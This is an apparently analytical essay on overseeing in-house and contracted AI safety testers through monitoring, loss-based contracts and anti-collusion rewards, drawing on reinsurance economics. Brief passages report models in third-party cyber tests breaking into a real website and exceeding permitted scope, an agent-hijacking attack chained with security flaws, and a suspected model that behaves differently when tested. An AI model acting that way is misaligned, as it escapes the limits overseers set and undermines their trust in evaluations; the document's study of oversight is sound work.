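# Overseeing in-house and contracted AI safety teams: monitoring, loss-based contracts and the evidence for each

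## Safety work, moral hazard and the instruments for overseeing it

Companies that develop advanced AI models also do safety work on them. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, try to break the safeguards that block such help, and check whether the model acts against its instructions. Employees do some of this work, and outside organisations do some under agreements with the developer. In both cases, the result depends on effort that others find hard to observe, and most of the harm from a failure falls on people other than the tester. Economists call this problem moral hazard and have studied it for decades in insurance, auditing and employment. The two broad remedies they describe are to monitor the work more closely and to tie the pay of those who do it to the losses that follow.

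### The same test, inside and outside

To find out before release whether a new model can break into computer systems, a developer's testers set up a practice network, give the model some tools and record how far it gets. A high score shows that the model can do it, whoever runs the test. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have stopped early. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability by rewriting prompts, adding tools and allowing more attempts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had little time with OpenAI's model o3 and expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

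A safety team that stops work too early can miss a serious vulnerability. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers, from a government body called the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they found a way to combine the flaws with a second kind of attack, one that hijacks the AI system itself, and the combination worked about half the time. Had the team stopped at its first judgment, OpenAI would have received a reassuring report and could hardly have told it from a thorough one.

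When employees run such a test, managers can check the code, logs, computing bill and model transcripts on the company's own systems, and can ask for a rerun the same afternoon. They cannot see a test that nobody thought of, or a doubt that an employee kept quiet because the launch date was near. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A missed failure is weak evidence about how hard the testers worked, because careful people miss things too.

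An outside firm runs the same test on its own machines. Management sees the agreed scope, the invoice, the report and any traces the testing leaves on the developer's servers. Even those traces may be missing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention where needed" for outside testers, which means the company keeps no copy of the prompts and answers. Management can't see the firm's test environment either. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to cut one exercise off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and a model broke into a real website whose domain happened to match the name of the fictional target. According to *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI learned of this on July 29, 2026, when Irregular notified it. The UK AI Security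 Institute, a government body, discovered on July 28 that models in one of its own tests had gone outside the permitted range, and told OpenAI on August 3.

The developer knows less about outside testers' work than about its employees' work, but it does not know how hard either group tried.

### Moral hazard and the terms around it

Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the loss and cannot see the effort. The term comes from insurance, where it became common in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as a name for insured people's tendency to guard their property less carefully.

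An invented example shows why both halves of the definition matter. One more week of elicitation would cost a testing firm $50,000 and cut the chance of missing a dangerous capability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. A miss would cause $100 million of harm, so the extra week would reduce expected harm by $2 million. But if the firm bears only 1 per cent of any harm, the week saves it just $20,000, and it does better to stop. If the developer could see whether the firm worked the extra week, it would write the week into the contract. Otherwise, it might raise the firm's share of the harm above 2.5 per cent, so that the week would save the firm more than it costs. The firm would then owe more than $2.5 million after a miss, which a small organisation may not have. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause.

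The same temptation exists in real markets. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that hired and paid auditors to measure their pollution. An audit often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that the auditors submitted reports after skipping at least some of them.

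Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more than the principal about its own effort. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced moral hazard to this gap in knowledge, because the two cannot write a contract about actions that one of them cannot observe. An agent in this sense is a person or an organisation, not one of the "AI agents" that software companies sell. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), however, applies the same theory to those systems and treats their human users as principals.

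Monitoring means gathering direct information, at a cost, on how the agent does the work. Holmstrom called it the "natural remedy", but said complete observation is usually impossible or too expensive. Under a loss-sensitive contract, the price or the agent's pay changes with losses, so the principal needs to observe only the losses.

Two parties are affiliated when they belong to the same corporate group or organisation. Doherty and Smetters (2002), in *Moral Hazard in Reinsurance Markets*, apply the word to insurers within one financial group. A developer's in-house safety team is affiliated with the developer because its members are the developer's employees. An independent testing firm is not affiliated, even if its staff spend months working in the developer's office. Affiliation matters here mainly because it tends to make monitoring cheap, though an unaffiliated firm can also be cheap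 to monitor when its staff work on site.

### The instruments

Monitoring and loss-based contracts each take several forms, and some common arrangements are neither. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from models of pay alone to a broader view in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money. The examples below are invented unless they name a source.

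| Instrument | Example |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Outside specialists reviewed the methods by which OpenAI had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and recommended changes. |
| Repeat testing of a sample | In the experiment by Duflo and colleagues, every auditor knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of an unannounced check by an independent agency. |
| Reporting lines | The head of safety testing answers to a committee of the board, and the executive in charge of the launch has no say over her promotion. |
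| Fee holdback | The developer pays 80 per cent of the fee on delivery and the rest a year later, if no missed capability has come to light. |
| Penalties | Under Gujarat's rules, an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification. |
| Retention | A reinsurer pays only for losses above $10 million, so the insurer that took the precautions bears the first $10 million itself. |
| Insurance | A testing firm buys liability cover, and its premium goes up after a claim. |
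| Equity | Employees hold shares in the developer, and the shares fall after a serious incident. |
| Long-term relationship | A testing firm expects to work on next year's models and would lose that work after a careless report. |
| Rules on selection and payment | In Gujarat the experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. |

Inspection, repeat testing and reporting lines produce information or get it to someone who will act on it. Reporting lines can matter even within a single company. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency in which the internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings.

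Holdbacks and retention depend on losses. Penalties can depend on either losses or monitoring, since a regulator may punish an auditor after a disaster or after a failed spot check. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings, so it was based on monitoring and didn't require a disaster to take effect. This difference matters for AI because the most important losses may be very rare.

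Other instruments in the table have mixed effects on incentives. Insurance moves the loss from the tester to the insurer, which restores the original moral hazard unless the tester retains part of the loss or the premium depends on claims. An employee who holds shares loses money if there is an accident but also gains from an early and profitable release. A testing firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to be agreeable if the client dislikes bad news.

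A tester's pay can depend on the findings of an assessment or on later losses, and the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI states that it never makes payment to outside assessors contingent on the results of an assessment. This rule is sensible because a tester who earns more for a clean report will tend to write one. Under a loss-sensitive contract, pay would instead depend on losses after the assessment. Such a contract has its own bias, because if only missed dangers cost the tester money, the tester will raise too many false alarms.

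### Two directions of oversight

So far the developer has been the principal and the safety team the agent. The public can also be seen as the principal, with the developer as its agent. Outsiders can't see how much care the developer takes, and the people who do safety work are the public's monitors. Discussions of "independent oversight" often confuse these two relationships, even though an arrangement that serves the developer well can serve the public badly.

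The public seldom has a source on AI safety that is both well informed and credible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that company statements draw on inside knowledge but come from an interested party, while outsiders may be free of that conflict but see too little to judge the risk. The paper also describes pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Closer monitoring by management would then make matters worse, because management is the source of the pressure. So would a holdback that the developer can release or keep as it likes, because it would discourage testers from speaking candidly as well as from slacking.

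Both relations were present in a pilot review that the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises, so it was monitoring them while they assessed its monitoring of the agents. OpenAI then received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

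Outside organisations can play two roles. A contracted safety team does safety work for the developer to use, while an outside assessor reports on the developer's safety to other people. The distinction depends on who the work is for, not who funds it, since a developer may well pay its assessor. One organisation can do both jobs, sometimes under one agreement. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 call the tester "Supplier", treat its work product as OpenAI's confidential information and require written approval before publication. These are terms for a contracted team, but OpenAI also presents such work to the public as independent evaluation.

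Goodfire is a similar case. In November 2026 OpenAI named it as one of four embedded assessors, outside organisations whose staff work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. These are ordinary precautions when a client supervises a supplier, but when the public wants the company examined, they let the company influence its own examination.

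### A hypothesis from reinsurance

Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, suggests that monitoring suits in-house safety teams and loss-based contracts suit contracted ones. A reinsurer pays for an insurer's large losses but cannot easily see how carefully the insurer chose its customers or settled their claims. Doherty and Smetters found signs that reinsurers monitor insurers in their own group and rely on loss-sensitive premiums with the rest. Their explanation is that information costs less to get inside a group, and a reinsurer that can monitor an insurer has less need to influence it through premiums.

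Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that a developer should monitor its in-house safety team and tie the pay of outside firms to losses. The parallel with reinsurance is loose in places. An insurer pays its reinsurer a premium that can rise after losses, whereas a developer pays its testers, so their fee would have to fall after a failure. Insurers also have assets to lose and a steady record of claims in dollars, while a testing nonprofit may have few assets and an AI developer may have no history of serious losses on which to base a price. Researchers also disagree about how much moral hazard there is in reinsurance, and *Testing for moral hazard in reinsurance markets* concludes that it is not a serious issue in the US market. Finally, the hypothesis treats only the developer as the principal, so it does not directly address how the public should oversee the developer.

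No known study directly compares monitoring with loss-based pay for AI safety teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires evidence from trades that have tried both instruments, along with what AI developers have disclosed about their own arrangements.

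## What contract theory predicts

The case for watching employees and paying outside firms by results comes from a theory about how to reward effort that the principal, the party paying for the work, can't see. In this theory, pay that varies with results costs more because most people dislike risk, and a team that may lose its fee after an incident will ask for a higher fee at the start. A principal who could see the work would avoid this cost by paying a fixed sum for careful work and nothing for careless work. Otherwise, variable pay is worth its cost only to the extent that results carry information about effort.

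### Pay as evidence about effort

Holmstrom considered a principal who observes an outcome x but not the agent's effort a. Luck also affects x, so careful work can end badly. The function f(x, a) gives the probability of each outcome at each level of effort. The agent gets satisfaction u(w) from a wage w and bears a burden V(a) from the effort. The agent dislikes risk, so u′(w), the added satisfaction from one more dollar, falls as the wage rises. To keep the algebra short, suppose the principal is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average amount it keeps.

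The principal chooses a wage for every possible outcome. Two conditions limit its choice. The agent must expect to do at least as well as it would elsewhere, or it will not sign. And once it has signed, the effort that the principal wants must also be the effort that suits the agent best. Holmstrom wrote the condition on effort in terms of small changes: a little more effort must raise the agent's expected satisfaction from pay by exactly as much as it adds to the burden. In symbols,

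∫ u(w(x)) · fₐ(x, a) dx = V′(a),

where fₐ is the rate at which the probability of outcome x changes as effort rises.

Let λ stand for what the principal would gain if the agent demanded slightly less to sign, and μ for what it would gain if the condition on effort were slightly easier to meet. Now raise the wage by one dollar at a single outcome x. The principal pays that dollar with probability f, so the change costs it f. The agent finds the contract more attractive, which is worth λ·u′(w)·f to the principal. The change also affects the agent's reason to work, which is worth μ·u′(w)·fₐ. Under the best contract the cost and the gains balance at every outcome:

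f = λ·u′(w)·f + μ·u′(w)·fₐ

Dividing both sides by u′(w)·f gives Holmstrom's condition:

1/u′(w) = λ + μ · fₐ/f

The left side rises with the wage, so it can stand for the level of pay. On the right, λ sets a base high enough for the agent to accept the contract. The ratio fₐ/f is the proportional change in the likelihood of an outcome when the agent works a little harder. It is positive for outcomes that harder work makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The multiplier μ determines how much pay varies with that ratio. Holmstrom proved that μ is above zero whenever effort is a burden to the agent and affects the outcome, so a fixed wage is never quite the best contract when the principal sees only results.

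A statistician inferring effort from an outcome would use the same ratio, fₐ/f. Holmstrom conceded that it is "not quite accurate" to read the contract as based on this inference, because a principal who knows the contract can work out what effort a rational agent will choose. The agent loses money after bad luck even though the principal knows it was careful, because it would not have been careful under a contract that excused bad luck.

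Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks. With one set of numbers, if the owner can see the repairman's effort, he is paid a flat wage of ¼ and supplies effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time, the repairman's effort falls to ½, and his wage starts at 1/16 for a machine that breaks at once and rises the longer it runs.

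The condition also affects how a penalty should vary with the size of a loss. If care changes only the chance of an accident, then fₐ/f is the same for a small accident and a large one, so the size of the damage is not evidence of how much care was taken. Holmstrom showed that in this case the best policy from a risk-neutral insurer has a deductible and no other sharing of losses. By the same reasoning, a testing firm that overlooked a flaw should lose one fixed sum, whether the attacker did $5 million of damage or $50 million.

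### Which signals belong in the contract

Suppose that the principal can also see a signal y, such as an inspector's report. The condition keeps its form, but the ratio becomes fₐ(x, y, a)/f(x, y, a), and pay should depend on y if the ratio changes with y while x stays the same. The signal is useless if the joint probability splits into two parts,

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because effort then affects only the part that contains x, and anyone who already knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. A second tester who merely copies the first tester's report supplies a signal of this sort. Holmstrom proved that a contract using y can make both parties strictly better off if, and only if, y adds information about effort. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

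Even a very noisy signal is useful, because the principal can give it a weight so small that the extra risk to the agent is negligible while the extra incentive is not. A signal can also be useful without measuring effort directly. Suppose the machine in the repairman example can also fail because of a part he does not control. An owner who can tell which part failed should pay him more after a failure that was outside his control. Similarly, a safety contract could let the contractor keep its fee when a leaked password, rather than a flaw in its testing, caused the incident.

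*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says the principle is regarded as the most robust result in the moral hazard literature and has influenced research on executive pay, insurance and regulation. But the original proof assumes that checking small changes in effort is enough. An agent who doesn't want to work slightly less might still prefer to do almost nothing.

The principle also does not show how much a signal is worth. Holmstrom assumed that the principal gets the signal free, and noted that the gain may occasionally be negligible. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe conditions under which the gains from a more precise measure fall towards zero. A developer deciding whether to pay for an inspection therefore also needs to estimate whether the gain would exceed the price.

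The formula shows how monitoring reduces the dependence of pay on losses. When an inspection and an outcome are independent, the ratio fₐ/f is the sum of one term for each, and μ multiplies both. In the repairman example, μ is smaller when the owner can tell which part failed, because less variation in pay is needed to make effort worthwhile. Pay therefore depends less on the outcome. If the principal could observe effort perfectly, μ would be zero and the agent's pay would not depend on losses. When observation is imperfect, the best contract uses both signals, so only the fixed costs of setting up each one can justify using monitoring or loss-based pay alone.

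### A worked example

In this invented example, a team looks for ways to make a released AI model help with cyberattacks. Careful work costs an extra $100,000 a year in testing. A severe incident occurs when an attacker exploits a weakness that the extra testing would probably have found. A near miss occurs when an outsider reports such a weakness before anyone exploits it. A careful team always passes the inspection in the last row.

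| What the developer can observe | Chance in a year if the team neglects the extra testing | Chance if it does the testing | Penalty that makes the testing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incident | 2% | 1% | $10 million |
| Near miss | 40% | 20% | $500,000 |
| Inspection that finds neglect | 50% | 0% | $200,000 |

Each penalty is the cost of care divided by the amount by which care reduces the chance of paying. For the severe incident, the penalty is $100,000 divided by 0.01, or $10 million. These figures assume a risk-neutral team, which considers only average costs.

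With only two levels of effort, the counterpart of fₐ/f is 1 − (the outcome's probability under neglect ÷ its probability under care). Neglect doubles the chance of both a severe incident and a near miss, so each scores −1 and is equally strong evidence of neglect. But near misses are twenty times as common. Holmstrom's rough guide to a signal's value is how much it makes the ratio vary, and by that measure the record of near misses carries about 25 times as much information about the team's care as the record of severe incidents.

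A contractor with $2 million in assets cannot pay a $10 million penalty. It can lose at most $2 million, so the extra testing saves it 1 per cent of that, or $20,000 a year, at a cost of $100,000. It will skip the testing, and raising the penalty in the contract will not change that. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed accidents caused by parties in this position, including both individuals and firms. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that care has no monetary cost in Shavell's analysis. When care does cost money, paying for it leaves the contractor with less to lose in a later incident, which slightly offsets the cost. Here the offset is worth $1,000 a year, too little to change the contractor's decision.

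Penalizing near misses avoids the problem, because the contractor can afford to pay $500,000. An employee usually can't, so an in-house team's penalty would have to come out of bonuses or future pay.

If the team were risk-neutral and had enough money, the developer would write the near-miss penalty into the contract, raise the basic fee by the $100,000 that a careful team expects to lose on average, and never pay for an inspection. Holmstrom set this case aside at the outset because a risk-neutral agent can bear the consequences of its own work.

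Now suppose that the team dislikes risk. Economists often approximate the extra pay that a risk-averse party demands, its risk premium, as ½ · r · variance, where r measures the dislike of risk. Here r is 0.000002 per dollar, which means that the team would give up $10,000 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $100,000. Even a careful team has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay $500,000, so the variance is 500,000² × 0.2 × 0.8, or 40 billion, and the premium is about $40,000 a year. The inspection creates no such premium, because a careful team never fails it.

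The approximation is tolerable here. A full calculation, which holds r constant as wealth changes, also accounts for a risk-averse team needing a smaller penalty to be careful. It gives a near-miss penalty of about $442,000 and a premium of about $37,000.

For the severe incident, the full calculation gives a penalty of about $1.7 million instead of $10 million, and the contractor could barely pay this smaller amount. It would want about $108,000 a year to risk most of its assets, which is more than the testing costs. Risk aversion therefore eases the judgment-proof problem but does not make severe incidents a good basis for pay.

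### Why the cheaper instrument differs

We assume that an inspection costs the developer $20,000 a year if the team is in-house and $150,000 if the team works for a contractor. The gap is plausible because an inspector at a contractor must first negotiate access to the contractor's machines and learn an unfamiliar test environment.

Inspection costs $20,000 in-house, which is less than the $40,000 risk premium that comes with the near-miss penalty. At the contractor, inspection costs $150,000, so the penalty is cheaper. The team's dislike of risk, the work and the cost of care are the same in both cases, so the choice changes only because of the cost of inspection.

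Economists first made this argument about the boundaries of firms. As Doherty and Smetters recount, Oliver Williamson argued in 1985 that markets rely on prices to resolve conflicts between separate organisations, while monitoring can be more efficient inside an organisation, where more information is available. Michael Riordan and Jacques Crémer later built models of firms that buy their suppliers, in which cheap monitoring inside the firm replaces contractual incentives. Doherty and Smetters then applied the idea to insurers.

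The split appears only if the risk premium lies between the two inspection costs, which in this example means r between 0.000001 and 0.0000075. A large testing company with many clients may be barely affected by a $500,000 penalty. If its r were 0.0000005, it would want a premium of about $10,000, and results-based pay would be far cheaper than inspecting it. A small nonprofit that could lose a year's payroll might be so averse to the risk that a $150,000 inspection would cost less than the premium. The same reasoning suggests that employees should carry little of this risk, because a company can spread a penalty over many projects, while a few employees would have to pay it from their household budgets.

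Oversight also has to be worth its total cost. The extra testing cuts the chance of a severe incident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself if an incident would cost the developer more than $10 million. That threshold rises to $12 million with the in-house inspection added, and to $14 million with the near-miss premium added. With a yearly inspection at the contractor, it rises to $25 million. If that inspection were the developer's only instrument and an incident would cost it less than $25 million, it would do better to let the contractor neglect the testing. If most of the harm falls on the public, the developer's own cost may be below the threshold even when the total harm is far above it.

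### Inspecting only when there is a reason

So far the developer has either inspected every year or never inspected. Holmstrom pointed out that a principal can save money by inspecting only after a bad outcome, or only at random. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for organisations that pay an AI provider to generate text or code and cannot tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper model. Under its contracts, the buyer first sees a cheap, rough signal, such as the length of the answer, and depending on that signal may then pay for a detailed evaluation, for instance by human reviewers.

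In the safety example, a near miss can serve as the cheap signal. The developer inspects only after a near miss, and the team forfeits money only if the inspection finds neglect. A neglectful team has a near miss 40 per cent of the time and fails half of the inspections that follow, so it forfeits the money 20 per cent of the time. A forfeit of $500,000 is therefore enough to deter neglect. A careful team also has near misses, but it passes the inspection and loses nothing, so it needs no risk premium.

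| Arrangement | Sum the team stands to lose | Yearly cost of oversight, in-house | Yearly cost of oversight, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each near miss | $500,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Inspection every year | $200,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Inspection only after a near miss | $500,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 |
| Inspection in one year out of four, at random | $800,000 | $5,000 | $37,500 |

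Inspection is now the cheaper choice for contractors as well as employees, which weakens the simple prediction that developers should monitor employees and pay contractors by results. Developers would still use a contractor's results, but mainly to decide when to inspect its work more closely.

If the developer randomly inspected one year in ten, it would pay only $15,000 a year and would need a forfeit of $2 million, all that the contractor owns. Saig and colleagues found that, mathematically, the buyer can always cut the cost further by inspecting less often and raising the payment that depends on the inspection. They call this result unrealistic and propose two restrictions, either of which restores a sensible optimum. One caps the payment after an inspection at what the provider would have received without one. The other removes the buyer's power to commit in advance to a given frequency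 of inspection.

The restriction on commitment describes a real difficulty. Once a contractor has signed and, as expected, done careful work, the developer gains nothing by spending $150,000 to confirm it. A contractor that expects the developer to skip the inspection for this reason has no reason to be careful. A standing rule that every near miss leads to an inspection by an outside body would be harder to abandon. The table also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. If they do, a careful contractor could lose $800,000 over one wrong finding, and would again require a risk premium.

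Even these contracts can't always make a project worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, but the buyer can verify it only by paying 1 for an inspection, which uses up the whole gain. The same happens in the safety example if a severe incident would cost the developer exactly $25 million and only a yearly inspection would make the contractor careful.

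### Work that the measure leaves out

One problem with the near-miss penalty, which the arithmetic leaves out, is that the team may have some control over the record. Suppose outsiders report weaknesses to the team, and the team can close an embarrassing report as a duplicate. A neglectful team that wrongly closes every second report will show near misses in 20 per cent of years, the same as a careful team. This saves it $100,000 a year in expected penalties, as much as careful testing would have saved, and may take only a few minutes of work. The developer also loses reports it could have used to repair the model.

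Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employment contracts often specify a fixed wage when the standard theory recommends pay that varies with results. Their explanation is that strong pay for one task draws effort away from the others. If an agent divides its time between a task that the principal can measure and one that the principal cannot, any reward for the measured task means the agent gives up more pay by spending time on the other. When the neglected task matters enough, the principal does best to pay a fixed wage and rely on the effort people make anyway because they take some interest in their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that this can hold even when good, objective measures exist and agents respond strongly to incentives.

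Much safety work is hard to measure in this way. A team can count the weaknesses it finds and the reports that come in from outside, but nobody counts the hours an engineer spends thinking about an attack that no test covers yet, or the doubts she raises about a colleague's design. A team that loses $500,000 for each near miss will concentrate on the weaknesses that outsiders are likely to report. Weaknesses that a hostile government would keep to itself never produce a near miss, so the penalty gives the team no reason to look for them.

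This argument leads to the same split between employees and outsiders without relying on the price of inspection. According to its abstract, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* explains why employment is sometimes better than independent contracting, even when neither side has special skills or equipment and the agent can borrow freely. A contractor whose fee depends on one measure loses money by moving to unmeasured tasks, while an employee on a fixed wage does not. Open-ended work, such as looking for unfamiliar dangers, therefore fits employment better, and a contract with penalties suits work whose results someone else can check, such as trying to break a specified safeguard within a fixed period.

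Near misses are harder for a team to conceal when someone else keeps the record. The reports could go to another department, or to an outside body that passes them on. But independent record-keeping does not help with tasks that leave no record, and a penalty pulls effort away from those tasks even when every near miss is known.

### Threats that a close principal does not carry out

In the worked example, a team that fails an inspection always loses its money. A manager who works beside the team may find that hard to enforce. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that easier access to information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives. In his framework, better information makes the principal's promise not to renegotiate less credible, which can make it harder to commit to threats.

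Knowing how much effort a team made helps a manager decide whether to penalize it, but knowing how valuable the team is can make her reluctant to do so. If she reads the logs after a near miss and sees that the team did the testing, she should let it keep its bonus, as the informativeness principle recommends. But suppose she sees that the team skipped the testing, and she also knows that its members are talented, that one of them has just had a difficult year, and that the next model is due in a month. Replacing them would hurt the project, so she overlooks the lapse. A distant client who knew only that the contractor had failed its inspection would find it easier to withhold the money or hire another firm.

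If the team expects its manager to forgive half of its failures, a $200,000 forfeit deters it no more than a $100,000 forfeit that is always enforced. To restore the original deterrent, the developer must double the forfeit to $400,000, which makes it more painful to enforce. In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer (2009) extended this reasoning to honesty, arguing that cutting the flow of information between principal and agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

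Doherty and Smetters cite Crémer's work in support of monitoring inside firms. It supports the prediction that pay inside firms will depend less on results, but it casts doubt on the hopeful explanation, which is that a company makes little use of penalties with its own staff because monitoring already keeps them careful. The company may instead have given up penalties because it knows its staff too well to impose them, and the staff may take less care as a result. Both explanations fit the same contracts, so a researcher would need to compare the quality of the work to tell which is right.

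Holmstrom noted that employment contracts rarely mention monitoring, but that firms still honour an unwritten understanding that good work will be rewarded, because they care about their reputation as employers. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001), the value of a continuing relationship sustains such informal agreements, and bringing the work in-house changes each side's temptation to break them. Whether employment makes threats and promises more or less credible therefore depends on what each side would lose if the relationship ended.

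### When the safety team is itself the monitor

A safety team can also be the monitor, reporting to a board, a regulator or the public on what others at the company have built. The theory then involves three parties: a principal who wants the truth, a monitor who may find it, and an agent who may prefer the monitor to keep quiet.

Jean Tirole analysed this arrangement in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a supervisor sometimes obtains hard evidence about the agent and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. Much of AI testing fits this model fairly well. A tester who has broken a safeguard can show the attack, and others can rerun it to check that it works. So a tester cannot fake a working attack, but can leave a real one out of the report and write that the safeguard held.

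Suppose an executive gains $300,000 if a model comes out on schedule, and a tester has found an attack that would delay it. The executive has reason to offer the tester favours worth up to $300,000 to stay silent, such as cash, a promotion, a larger budget or next year's testing contract. The board can prevent the deal by offering the tester a reward worth at least as much for reporting the attack, which makes honest reporting expensive even in a company where nobody takes bribes. The reward doesn't encourage false alarms as long as the tester must present an attack that others can reproduce. That safeguard isn't available for findings that rest on judgment, such as a suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

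Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, applied this reasoning to shareholders, a manager and an auditor. They found that an auditor is useful only if it has good information and the manager has a lot to lose. They also found that shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if punishments could be unlimited and audits were free, because a heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer and so makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

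The risk of bribery is a serious objection to saving money through rare inspections and large forfeits. With yearly inspections, a neglectful contractor would pay an inspector up to $200,000 to overlook the neglect. If the developer inspects only one year in four, the forfeit is $800,000, and the contractor would pay up to that amount. The cheaper schedule therefore needs an inspector who would refuse a larger bribe.

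Kofman and Lawarree's model distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but do not collude. An in-house safety team resembles the internal auditor. It already has access and knows the systems, but the executives whose products it tests also influence its members' careers. This closeness makes the team easier for the developer to oversee, which favors using employees, but it also makes the team a less reliable monitor of the developer for anyone else.

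A board could use external testers to check the internal team. If an outside firm repeats the tests for one launch in five, an employee who has buried an attack faces a 20 per cent chance of exposure. To outweigh a favour worth $300,000, exposure would have to cost the employee $1.5 million. Few employees could pay that, though losing a career in the field might be a loss of nearly that size. More frequent checks would reduce the penalty needed but increase the cost of testing.

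Preventing all collusion may not be worthwhile. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, considered a principal who does not know whether its auditor is honest, so any reward for refusing bribes must go to honest auditors as well as dishonest ones. If one tester in ten would accept the executive's $300,000, the board has to offer that much to all ten to change one tester's behaviour. If the board doesn't pay, the dishonest testers weaken the deterrent, so the right choice depends on how common they are and how much harm a buried finding could do. For a flaw that might help someone make a biological weapon, the harm from a single buried finding could outweigh the cost of all ten rewards.

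The weak point in the 1993 model is its assumption that external auditors do not collude. In Gujarat, the plants paid their own outside auditors, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. A contracted safety team that depends on the developer for its next contract may be as expensive as an external auditor and have the divided loyalty of an internal one.

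## Panel data from reinsurance: affiliated and non-affiliated insurers

Economists can check the theory against real reinsurance contracts because some insurers buy cover from a company in their own financial group and others buy it from an unrelated one. Doherty and Smetters compared the two using eight years of American data. Their tables support the split between monitoring and loss-sensitive premiums less clearly than their summary suggests.

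### Why the insurer is the agent

A primary insurer, which sells policies to households and companies, buys reinsurance so that a hurricane or a wave of product liability lawsuits does not ruin it. The primary insurer decides which houses to cover, whether to inspect them first and how hard to contest an inflated claim, and the reinsurer pays part of the resulting losses. The reinsurer is therefore the principal and the primary insurer is the agent.

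Suppose an insurer has a retention of $10 million and a storm has already produced $12 million of claims. More adjusters would cost the insurer $200,000 and remove $1 million of inflated claims, but the reinsurer would get the whole saving. The insurer is most tempted to skip the adjusters after a catastrophe, when claims overwhelm it and it can pass the cost of settling them to the reinsurer.

This need to monitor claims may help explain why reinsurers exist. Lewis (2010), in *Reinsurers as financial intermediaries in the market for catastrophic risk*, noted that Hurricane Katrina cost primary insurers at most $79 billion, while a fall of about 0.5 per cent in American share prices is a loss of about $70 billion. Financial markets could therefore absorb such losses without an intermediary. Lewis's reasons for using one include the cost of gathering information about the risks and the moral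 hazard in handling claims after a disaster.

Prices also give indirect evidence of moral hazard. Froot and O'Connell found in 1997 that the premium per dollar of expected loss rises steeply for cover against the largest catastrophes. Doherty and Smetters think moral hazard explains part of this, since moral hazard grows with the amount of reinsurance. Reinsurers might also charge extra for bearing rare and enormous losses, but that extra charge should be small because hurricane losses have little to do with the rest of a diversified reinsurer's portfolio.

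### A model with two years of premiums

A reinsurer can make premiums depend on losses in two ways. Under retrospective rating, it adjusts a year's premium after the year ends, based on that year's losses. Under experience rating, it uses one year's losses to set the next year's premium. After heavy losses in 2026, an insurer might owe another $1 million for 2026 under retrospective rating, or pay $1 million more for its 2027 cover under experience rating.

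Doherty and Smetters put both into a two-year model with a risk-averse insurer and a risk-neutral reinsurer. Let W be the insurer's wealth before it pays for reinsurance or losses, P the premium, L the losses and S the retention. The insurer then ends the year with

W − P − L if L is no more than S, and

W − P − S if L is more than S.

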